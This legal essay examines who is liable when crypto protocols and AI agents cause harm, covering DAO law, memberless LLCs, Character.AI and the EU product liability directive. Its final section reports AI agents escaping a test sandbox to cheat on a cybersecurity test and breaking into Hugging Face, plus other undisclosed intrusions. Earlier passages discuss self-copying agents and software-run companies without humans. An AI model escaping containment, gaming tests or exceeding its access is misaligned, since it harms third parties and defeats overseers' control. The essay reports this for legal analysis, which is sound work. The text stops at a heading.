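Not having collected fees is a less reliable defence. Traders on Uniswap paid a 0.3% fee on each trade, all of which went to the people who supplied the pools with tokens. The code contained a switch that could divert a sixth of that fee, but nobody had turned it on, so the claim that Labs had unjustly profited from the frauds failed. Labs began charging a fee through its website in October 2023, after the period covered by the lawsuit, and DL News reports that token holders have since voted on activating the switch.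 Someone who lost money under the new arrangements could more easily show that Labs benefited.

Fees were also in dispute in the Tornado Cash cases. The pools paid the founders nothing. But users could pay a middleman to make a withdrawal harder to trace, and part of that payment usually went to holders of Tornado Cash's token who had registered to vote. A maker can therefore give up control of the central code and still earn money from services built around it.

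A website can also leave its maker some control. Labs had removed certain tokens from its site, but people could still trade them by other routes. Failla took this as a sign that the site and the exchange were separate. A claimant could use the same fact to argue that Labs was able to protect less technical users, who were unlikely to look for another route.

The courts disagreed most about what the defendants had to know. Failla wanted evidence that Labs knew about the particular frauds, while the Dutch judges relied on what Pertsev knew about laundering in general. They differed partly because they were applying different laws. But a recent New York case suggests that American claimants can also succeed by showing that a defendant had general knowledge, if they frame the claim differently.

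In her 2023 opinion, Failla compared suing Uniswap's makers to trying to hold the payment services Venmo or Zelle liable for a drug deal. In July 2026 a New York state judge let the state's attorney general proceed against the company that operates Zelle over frauds committed by Zelle users. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) explains that the claim concerns the company's own conduct. The company allegedly knew for years that criminals were exploiting the network, failed to add available safeguards and still advertised Zelle as safe. The allegations are still unproven, and an attorney general has powers that private claimants lack. Even so, claims based on a maker's own conduct seem more likely to succeed than claims that blame it for the acts of strangers.

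### From fixed code to an agent that chooses

That approach helps the 400 users in the running example, because the household agent misdirected the $2 million itself, without a stranger misusing it. The Uniswap plaintiffs compared the exchange to a self-driving car with a dangerous flaw, but Failla preferred the defendants' comparison to a self-driving car that somebody uses to rob a bank. The household agent is much closer to the flawed car, so its makers would lose the main argument that protected Uniswap's makers. The users could sue for negligence or, if the law treats the agent as a product, for a defect in it.

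People harmed by an AI agent's payment errors could not use the claim of aiding fraud that failed in March 2026, since there may have been no fraud. But in a negligence claim they would not have to prove actual knowledge, only that a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of this general kind. An expert can read a short smart contract and work out what it will do, but nobody can reliably predict what an AI agent will do, so an operator who gives one access to other people's bank accounts should expect some payments to go wrong.

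The same unpredictability helps the developer of the open-weight model. The Dutch judges could say that Tornado Cash worked as its founders had built it to, because the founders wrote its rules. A model's developer trains it without writing out each thing it will do. The developer also published a general tool with many lawful uses, which is close to what Failla protected. The operator chose the task and connected the agent to the money, and so has less of an excuse.

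Willett's description of the pools as tools does not fit an agent well. He stressed that the pools do nothing until a user makes a deposit or enters a password. The household agent decides for itself when to pay a bill and whom to pay, so it is harder to say that its users are operating it.

An AI agent can also usually be stopped, unlike the pools. Large models are too expensive to run on a blockchain, so an agent normally needs a server, which the host can switch off. In the running example, the three voting token holders might also be able to stop the agent. If their votes can change its instructions or spending limits, they are in much the same position as the people who held bZx's keys. Only the model's developer resembles Tornado Cash's founders, since it can't recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. An agent that copied itself from server to server would be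 harder to stop, but someone would still have had to launch it.

The American decisions give whoever controls a smart contract a reason to give up that control. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that one DAO statute requires smart contracts to be upgradable, while *Van Loon* leaves upgradable contracts open to sanctions. The CLARITY Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 but the Senate had not passed by March 2026, could strengthen this incentive by exempting blockchain developers who lack control from registration requirements. The exemption would not decide whether injured users can sue them. The Dutch judgment creates the opposite incentive, because the court blamed the maker for leaving out any means of control.

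Neither approach seems right for every kind of software. Giving up the key to a short program that experts have checked may be reasonable, and can even make users safer, as the theft from bZx suggests. Giving up control of an agent that chooses its own actions is much harder to justify, because nobody can check those actions in advance. A court could ask whether giving up control was reasonable at the time, given what the software might do. In the running example, an operator who launched the agent with no means of stopping it would probably fail that test. So would any token holder who had voted for the arrangement, and the users could at least look for the token holders.

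## Wyoming's DAO statutes and the company with no members

The investors in the bZx and Lido cases faced personal liability because nobody had registered a company. A DAO's members can avoid most of that risk by registering one, usually a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is a legal person separate from its owners, called members. It has its own property and debts, and its members are generally not personally liable for those debts.

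In return, claimants get a company with a registered name, so they know whom to sue. The company must keep a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts court papers on its behalf, so claimants don't have to serve it through a chat box, as the CFTC did with Ooki. The company's money is also separate from its members' money, so a member's personal creditors normally can't take it before injured users can claim it.

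### Wyoming's DAO company

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) lets any person form a DAO company by filing articles of organisation, a short founding document, with the state. The company needs only one member, and the person who files need not be a member. The company must include "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC" in its name, keep a registered agent in Wyoming and give a public identifier for the smart contracts that run it. Wyoming's ordinary LLC law governs everything else, including limited liability.

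At first, a company could choose to be "algorithmically managed", which by default put a smart contract in charge. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) removed that option. Management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts, and someone must be able to update every smart contract the company uses. Wyoming therefore requires the kind of key that Tornado Cash's founders gave up. The act also dissolves a DAO company if it no longer has a human in control or if all its members have withdrawn. Any interested party can ask a court to order the dissolution.

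These rules fit an AI agent only loosely. Since 2022, code has had to rely on a blockchain to count as a smart contract. The household agent in the running example runs on a rented server, so it would probably be just a tool that the members use. The act also doesn't define control. If three token holders could rewrite the agent's instructions but had not looked at it for a year, a court would have to decide whether that unused power counts as control. Another rule dissolves a company that approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year, but an agent's daily bill payments would presumably count as actions by the company.

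### The nonprofit association

A second law, the *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024), suits DAOs with many members. It lets at least 100 members form an association for a common nonprofit purpose, and a court can infer their agreement from their behavior. The association may run a profitable business, but it must spend the profits on its purpose and may not pay dividends. It can still pay members reasonable compensation, even for voting, and buy back their membership interests, so a token holder might make money from it.

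The association is a legal entity separate from its members, who are not liable for its wrongs "merely because" they belong to it or help to manage it. This is nearly the reverse of the Lido ruling, in which taking part in governance made an investor a possible partner. Members are still liable for their own wrongs. If a member had voted down a cap on the agent's payments, the users could sue that member for negligence, but they would have to prove that the member owed them a duty of care and that the cap would have prevented the loss.

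Miles Jennings of Andreessen Horowitz and David Kerr promoted the law in an article that the P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* quotes. They say the law makes service of process easy and protects members' privacy from the federal government. The first claim is only partly true, because appointing an agent to receive lawsuits, which costs five dollars, is optional. If an association has no agent, a claimant must identify and serve an administrator or, failing that, a member, and the members' privacy makes this harder.

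The fifty token holders in the running example are too few for this law, which requires at least 100 members. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, keeps that threshold and mostly tidies the wording. An association that shrinks below 100 members normally becomes an ordinary nonprofit association, for which the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* requires only two members. That act protects members in much the same way, and the fifty holders could use it if they gave up dividends. Funders who want a share of the profits would choose the LLC.

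### How Bayern removes the last member

Both Wyoming laws assume that there are people behind the organisation. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American LLC law in general doesn't require any. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that cryptocurrency lets software control money without a bank account in anyone's name, and suggested a company with no members as a legal form for such software. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

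1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, under which the company will do whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The software is still property, and the company is the legal person. But the operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions, so in practice the software can buy a house or hire a lawyer through the company. An LLC suits this better than a corporation because, as *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* points out, the law requires a corporation's managers to be human.

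The fourth step is the controversial one. More than twenty states base their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern's short answer, in Oxford Law Blogs (2019), is that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change or remove. The longer argument is that the model law lists the dissolution rules that founders cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. New York's statute expressly allows a company to go 180 days without members, and Virginia's sets no default limit.

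### Scherer's objections

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this reading in a series of blog posts and in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also thinks references to members and managers throughout the statutes show that legislators expected humans to be in charge. On this view, courts would reject a company run by software as an absurd result, even if the literal wording allowed it.

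Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for companies without members. Virginia even lets people form an LLC before it has any. Bayern has the stronger argument about the wording, but legislators wrote these provisions for modest purposes, such as letting lawyers keep newly formed companies ready for future clients. A judge could accept a company that temporarily has no members but not one that permanently has none. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

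Bayern also doubts that a court would want to intervene. Suppose a robot's company buys a house, and the neighbours learn who is behind it eight months later. Dissolving the company would disrupt a completed sale without making anyone better off, and the neighbours may have no right to sue. This argument is persuasive for a company that has done no harm, but the 400 users in the running example would have a claim and a good reason to want a court in charge of the company's money.

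Dissolving the company would not deprive claimants of a defendant either. Dissolution starts a winding-up period, which can last for years, and the company can sue and be sued until that period ends. Bayern makes this point to show that dissolution threatens software less than Scherer assumes.

A founder could also avoid the fourth step. Two LLCs can each be the other's only member, so both have a member. Or the founder could pay 1,000 scattered strangers to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no, so that no change can pass. The simplest method is to lie about having a member, which is hard to detect because operating agreements are private.

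Wyoming's 2022 rule would apply to the two companies that own each other, since no human controls either. The 1,000 strangers are a harder case, because all of them are human but none can change anything. The act requires a dissolved DAO company to file a statement of its intent to dissolve, but a company with no humans might never file one, and then someone would have to notice and go to court. The rule also covers only companies that choose DAO status, so a founder could instead register an ordinary Wyoming LLC and rely on Bayern's reading of the general statute.

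Utah also lets DAOs register with limited liability, but it has taken a different approach from Wyoming's. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses laws in Utah and Idaho that oppose legal personhood for AI. These laws would not obviously stop Bayern's method, which does not depend on a state recognising the software as a person. Wyoming's requirement of human control addresses the method more directly because it applies to the company.

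### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts that Bayern's method works and is alarmed by it. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) warns that a legal identity would let software hide what it is while it trades, accumulates wealth and does harm. Such a criminal enterprise would have no owner for the police to arrest. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) reports that LoPucki expected AI able to run a company by the 2070s. That estimate now looks late, since AI agents were already running small businesses in 2026, although they did it badly.

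LoPucki gives four reasons governments would struggle to prevent this. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. A company can easily move to another legal system. Governments, especially in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register. And because states compete for registrations, a company that one state turns away can register in another.

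According to Bayern, a founder needs only one willing state, because other states apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. Reyes noted in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021) that several states had recently changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by code. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to tell the Treasury which humans owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

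Wyoming is a partial counterexample. Although the state wanted DAOs to register there, it tightened its rules a year later to require a human in control. But a founder who dislikes that requirement can register in Virginia instead, so one state's requirement achieves little unless other states adopt it too.

Boing Boing replies that ordinary companies already behave much as LoPucki fears, and that governments seldom punish the people in charge. Bayern notes that people have long used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive property, and thinks the law should deal with the harm a company does, whoever governs it. A criminal can already hide behind a company with a false or paid member, but a company with no humans is still worse for the police, who lose any chance of finding someone to question or prosecute. The lack of members matters less to an injured user who only wants compensation,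 because the members of an ordinary LLC don't normally have to pay either.

### What the users could collect

Suppose the fifty token holders had registered a Wyoming DAO company before the agent misdirected the $2 million. The users could look up the company's name, sue it for the full amount and deliver the lawsuit to its registered agent, without having to link a wallet to a person or prove that anybody was a partner. But registration would also protect most of the people they could otherwise have sued. If the users won, they would collect only the $300,000 in the wallet, whereas without a company they might have recovered the other $1.7 million from one of the three voters.

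Limited liability has two main exceptions. It doesn't protect members from claims over their own negligence, so a member who personally set up the agent without safeguards could still have to pay. Courts also sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the veil. In *GreenHunter Energy v. Western Ecosystems Technology* (2014), Wyoming's Supreme Court allowed this against a parent company that had left its LLC without enough money and mixed the two firms' affairs. Veil-piercing cases are hard to win, and under either exception the claimant first has to find the members.

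A company with no members is worse for claimants in this respect because it has no current owner to pursue. The users could sue the founder for launching the agent carelessly, if they knew who the founder was. They might at least win quickly against the company itself. Bayern observes that anyone who sued the company could win by default unless the software could hire a lawyer or the founder had retained one in advance.

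Even so, the users would be better off with such a company than with an unregistered agent whose operator and funders nobody can find. The $300,000 would clearly belong to the company, so a court could apply it to the company's debts, although someone would still have to get hold of the key. Another option, suggested by Fagan (2026) in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, is to give ownership of an untraceable AI system on a cloud server to the first person who gains access to it and takes custody. That would put a human in charge again, but unless the new owner also took on the agent's debts, a stranger who broke into the household agent might claim the wallet ahead of the people the agent had harmed.

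How much users can recover therefore depends largely on how much money the company holds. Qu and colleagues feared that developers would use legal personhood for AI to shield themselves from liability, but an operator can already get much of that protection by putting a risky agent into a separate LLC with little money. Neither of Wyoming's DAO laws requires minimum assets or insurance. If the household company had kept only $10,000 in its wallet, the users could have won their whole case and still received $25 each.

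## Character.AI and the EU directive: product liability for software

Product liability lets an injured person sue the businesses that made or sold a product, regardless of who was operating it. The 400 users in the running example can't find the operator, but they can probably find out which company trained the model inside the agent. To win, they would have to show that software is a product, that this software was defective, and that the law compensates their kind of loss. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, whereas the European Union has settled the question by statute. The kind of loss is a bigger problem for these users, because product liability developed to cover injuries and property damage, and it usually excludes purely financial losses such as misdirected money.

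### What counts as a defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a thousand. A design defect affects every unit, because the design is unsafe. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, while others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A failure to warn is a defect if instructions or a warning could have reduced the danger.

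Manufacturing defects are rare in software because every copy is identical, though a corrupted download might count as one. The users would have a better chance arguing that the design was defective. If the household agent could pay any amount to anyone and permanently delete files, a payment limit and a backup would have been cheap alternatives. The users could also argue that nobody warned them to keep their own copies.

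Strict liability for defective design is less strict than it sounds. Courts that ask whether a better design was reasonable apply much the same test as in negligence, although they examine the product instead of the maker's conduct.

Whether software counts as a product still largely determines whom an injured person can sue and what they must prove. Someone injured by a defective hairdryer can sue the shop, the manufacturer and the maker of a faulty part without proving carelessness, whereas someone injured by a hairdresser generally has to prove carelessness and can usually sue only the hairdresser or the salon. Software companies often sell access over the internet and change the program every week, so they can plausibly call it a service. If a court agrees, the claimant loses strict liability and most of the other defendants. That leaves whoever ran the service, and in the running example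 nobody can find that person.

### The Garcia ruling

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the best-known American ruling on whether an AI system is a product. Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. According to Megan Garcia's complaint, her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III started using the app in April 2023, became attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the chatbot. Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

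Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the product claims, arguing that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Florida's highest court has adopted strict liability without defining "product", so Conway looked at other courts' decisions. They had generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and one had rejected a claim over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case where someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver. Courts were split on whether social media platforms were products.

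In May 2025 Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about the app's design, but not her claims about the ideas expressed in it. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had chatbots imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

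This distinction will be hard to apply to other chatbots. Nobody at the company wrote the replies, so a claimant can present almost any complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about how the company trained it. The 400 users would have less trouble, since they object to payments and deletions, not to anything the agent said.

The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the chatbots say. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. A later court might disagree with her, which would weaken claims like Garcia's but probably would not affect a claim about a misdirected payment.

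On negligence, Conway held that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care because they had released an app with foreseeable risks and could control those risks. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that it doesn't meet the control requirement because it can't recall published copies. The users would answer that the developer had complete control until it published the model.

Morrison Foerster's title overstates claimants' prospects. Conway was one trial judge applying one state's law, and she was only deciding a motion to dismiss, as were the judges in the bZx and Lido cases.

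### How Google stayed in the case

Google did not run Character.AI and argued that it was only an investor and a supplier of services, but Garcia described a closer connection. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left in 2021 to form Character.AI. In 2023 Google supplied the company with cloud computing in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model, and rehired both founders.

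Conway accepted two grounds for suing Google. One was that Google had made a component of the product. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the model was first built at Google, and that the app could not have worked without Google's specialised hardware.

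The other ground was that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI do wrong. This requires actual knowledge and substantial assistance, and the buyers of scam tokens on Uniswap had lost under a similar test. Garcia did better because she could point to research by Google's own employees on the dangers of its models. Conway also distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the services were open to everybody, because Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. Google rejected the ruling, and in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson says that the two companies are entirely separate and that Google made no part of the app.

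By this reasoning, the host in the running example is fairly safe, because it rents the same servers to anyone. The model's developer is more exposed because it published the actual component, not just similar technology, so the users could claim that the model itself was defective. But a general-purpose model that sometimes makes mistakes is not obviously defective if its developer never recommended it for paying bills. The users also could not easily claim that the developer helped to build the agent if it only put the model online.

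The token holders would face little risk from this kind of claim if they only supplied money. Google had invested through a convertible note, but Conway relied on what Google built, supplied and knew.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

The defendants never had to test these arguments at trial, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle with several families. ABC 17 News reported that the founders were part of the agreement and that the defendants had settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available at the time. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to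 finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months later, on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Besides facing lawsuits, the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, largely because AI models are expensive to run, according to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

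Character.AI reported between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The company announced two winning bids from an early December auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the app, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash from both bids totals $44.7 million, which is less than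 the company owes. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims against it. If the court agrees, the buyer can run the same app without paying for harm it caused under the previous owner, and people with claims must seek payment from the sale proceeds. Injured people's claims are usually unsecured, so they are paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Families who have not settled may therefore recover only part of any award. It is unclear whether those who settled had received everything the company owed them.

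Character Technologies was an identifiable company with an address and lawyers, and a court was willing to treat its software as a product, but it may still be unable to pay. Keeping Google in the case therefore mattered a great deal. Garcia had alleged that the 2024 deal with Google left behind "a shell of a company", and the price the business fetched at auction makes that description seem fairly apt.

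### Software under the EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles whether most software is a product or a service. It defines software as a product whether customers run it on their devices or use it over the internet, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is still not a product, so a chatbot that gives bad advice could raise a problem in Europe like the one in *Garcia*, but an agent that pays the wrong people should not.

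The directive defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, without dividing defects into three kinds. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An operator therefore could not escape liability simply by saying that nobody told the agent to do what it did.

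According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover a product only if it first reaches the EU market, or first goes into use there, after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. If the developer first released the model in the summer of 2026 and the operator launched the household agent in 2027, the agent would come under the new rules, but the developer could argue that the model comes under the old ones. A major update to the model after that date would bring it under the new rules, which treat a substantially modified product as a new one.

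Member states must also write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state misses that deadline, people there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but they might have a claim against the state.

### Who answers under the directive

The directive lists several possible defendants so that an injured person should usually find at least one of them inside the EU.

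| Defendant | When they are liable | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | Always, if the product is defective | The hidden operator, if they built the agent |
| Manufacturer of a defective component | If the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer chose or approved it | Possibly the model's developer |
| Importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | Probably nobody |
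| Fulfilment provider, which stores, packs or dispatches goods | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Nobody, since software needs no warehouse |
| Distributor | If nobody above can be identified in the EU and the distributor does not name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked | Any business that resold the agent |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think the platform itself supplied the product | Possibly an app store |

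The injured person can sue the manufacturers of the product and the component together, and each is liable for the whole loss. Only the last three kinds of defendant in the table are a fallback.

"Manufacturer" also covers anyone who has a product designed for them. If the fifty token holders paid a programmer to build the household agent, the users could argue that the holders' association is its manufacturer. People who only bought tokens in an existing service would fit that definition less easily.

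The one-month rule could be very useful against a hidden operator. A business that resold the agent could not satisfy the rule with a wallet address and would have to pay if it didn't know who its supplier was, so it has a good reason to find out before selling anything. The rule is weaker for app stores, because most of them display the seller's name and so don't appear to be the seller themselves. It doesn't help if users signed up on the agent's own website.

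The host would probably not be liable. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot work without it, and a rented server arguably fits that description. But the maker of a component is liable only if the component was defective, and the server did what it was supposed to do.

### Open models and abandoned agents

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers who share a program and, normally, non-profit organisations. If a business builds the program into a product it sells, the business, rather than the volunteer, is liable for the program's defects.

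An open-weight model is a harder case. A company that gives one away could argue that it charged nothing and collected no data. Users could reply that a free product can still be part of a commercial activity, and that companies often publish models to attract customers for paid services. They could also dispute whether the model is open source. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code people can freely use, change and share, but some developers publish a trained model without the code or data used to train it, under a licence that restricts its use. No court has yet said how much openness the exemption requires.

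Even without the exemption, the developer would have a good defence, because the maker of a component is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. The operator chose to connect a general-purpose model to 400 households' money, and if there was no limit on payments, that was probably the operator's decision too.

The directive is also relevant to the incentive to give up control that *Van Loon* created in the United States. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software still within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. In most cases, an operator should not be able to regain the defence by discarding every means of updating the agent, because users could argue that an agent able to rewrite its own instructions, with nobody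 able to correct it, was unsafe on the day it started.

### How the directive eases proof

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult with an AI model because even its developer may be unable to explain a particular decision. The directive therefore requires courts to presume some of these, and the defendant can then try to disprove them.

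A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works.

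The users would have little trouble showing a defect, because an agent that deletes the records it was supposed to store has plainly malfunctioned. In a claim against whoever made the agent as a whole, they would not need to know whether the cause was the model, the operator's instructions or a badly written connection to the storage system. In a claim against the model's developer, they would still have to show that the model was the defective part, though a court might accept that this was likely.

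None of this helps a claimant who cannot identify a defendant. A hidden operator will not hand over the agent's logs, and although the court could then presume a defect, the claimant would still not know whom to sue.

### Deleted files and misdirected money

The directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation for personal injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A user who loses a photo archive or a folder of medical records can claim the cost of restoring it, unless they can restore the files free of charge from a backup. A self-employed user who kept business invoices among the household bills could not claim for the invoices, because the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. National law determines whether users can also claim for the sentimental value of a lost photograph.

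The agent sent the $2 million to the wrong people, but the money was not damaged or destroyed. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and under the directive's preamble such a loss should not trigger liability by itself. If recovering the files costs $500 per user, the product claim would be worth $200,000 in total, a tenth of what the users lost in payments.

The users have one argument for recovering more. The directive covers all material losses that result from the destruction or corruption of data. If the agent paid the wrong accounts because it had corrupted the stored account numbers of the users' landlords and electricity companies, the $2 million could count as such a loss. If the stored numbers were intact and the agent used the wrong ones, the argument fails. Establishing which happened could depend on logs that only the operator has.

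Otherwise, the users would need another kind of claim under national law, such as negligence or breach of contract. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some of those claims easier. In certain cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters more to people who have lost only money than to people with deleted files, for whom it matters little because the product directive has its own presumptions.

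### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced a federal bill in September 2025 that would class AI systems as products. According to their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would make developers liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. Claimants would still have to show that something was wrong with the system, whereas some state bills would make developers liable even without a defect.

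Individuals, groups, and state and federal attorneys general could sue in federal court within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, so it would avoid the EU's difficulty with older software. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

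The bill uses the word "deployer" for anyone who uses or operates an AI system. A deployer would normally be liable only for substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. But if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer is liable to the same extent as the developer. If the developer is solvent and in court, and the deployer has neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case.

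The Character.AI bankruptcy illustrates what this would change. If another business had built the company's chatbots into its own service, people harmed by that service could make the business pay for defects in the chatbots. The business could then seek reimbursement from Character Technologies, but that right would be worth least in the cases where the rule applies. A small business could end up paying for a defect it had no means of finding. But the business, unlike most of the people injured, chose the supplier.

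The substitution rule does not help the 400 users, because it replaces a missing developer with an operator, and in their case the developer is known but the operator is missing. They would have to sue the model's developer for a defect in the model, and would face the same argument that the operator was to blame for the agent's design. Still, Durbin and Hawley's summary lists no exemption for open-source software, so the developer could not use the fact that it gave the model away as a defense.

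The rule could also apply to the three token holders who vote. If their votes control the agent, a court might find that they operate it and are therefore deployers. They would then be liable for the model's defects if its developer were bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. However, the definition of a deployer also includes people who use an AI system for personal purposes, so a literal reading would have the odd result of making the 400 households deployers too.

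Whether the users could recover the $2 million would depend on how the final law defined harm. American product liability, like the EU directive, generally excludes purely financial loss. But Durbin and Hawley describe a new federal right to sue when an AI system "causes harm", and their summary mentions harm to businesses as well as consumers, which suggests that harm would cover more than bodily injury. If Congress included lost money, the users could claim the full amount from the model's developer, provided they proved the model was defective. Otherwise, they would again have only a claim for the cost of their files and a negligence claim against an operator they cannot find.

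## The Hugging Face intrusion and the bills to make developers liable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI had built the agents and set them running, so it was both developer and operator, and it soon said publicly that they were its own. Unlike Shambaugh, a claimant would not have to search for a defendant. But no human had told the agents to break in, and American hacking law was written for people who intend to hack.

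### What happened

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Five days later, OpenAI reported that its agents were responsible and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later estimated that about 700 agents carried out the attack.

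Other developers have had similar incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its model Claude during cybersecurity exercises, and that Google confirmed intrusions by Gemini. Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two other sites in May. OpenAI had not disclosed these incidents and was probably not required to. The reporting laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for AI developers cover only the most serious incidents, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

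### The hacking law and its requirement of intent

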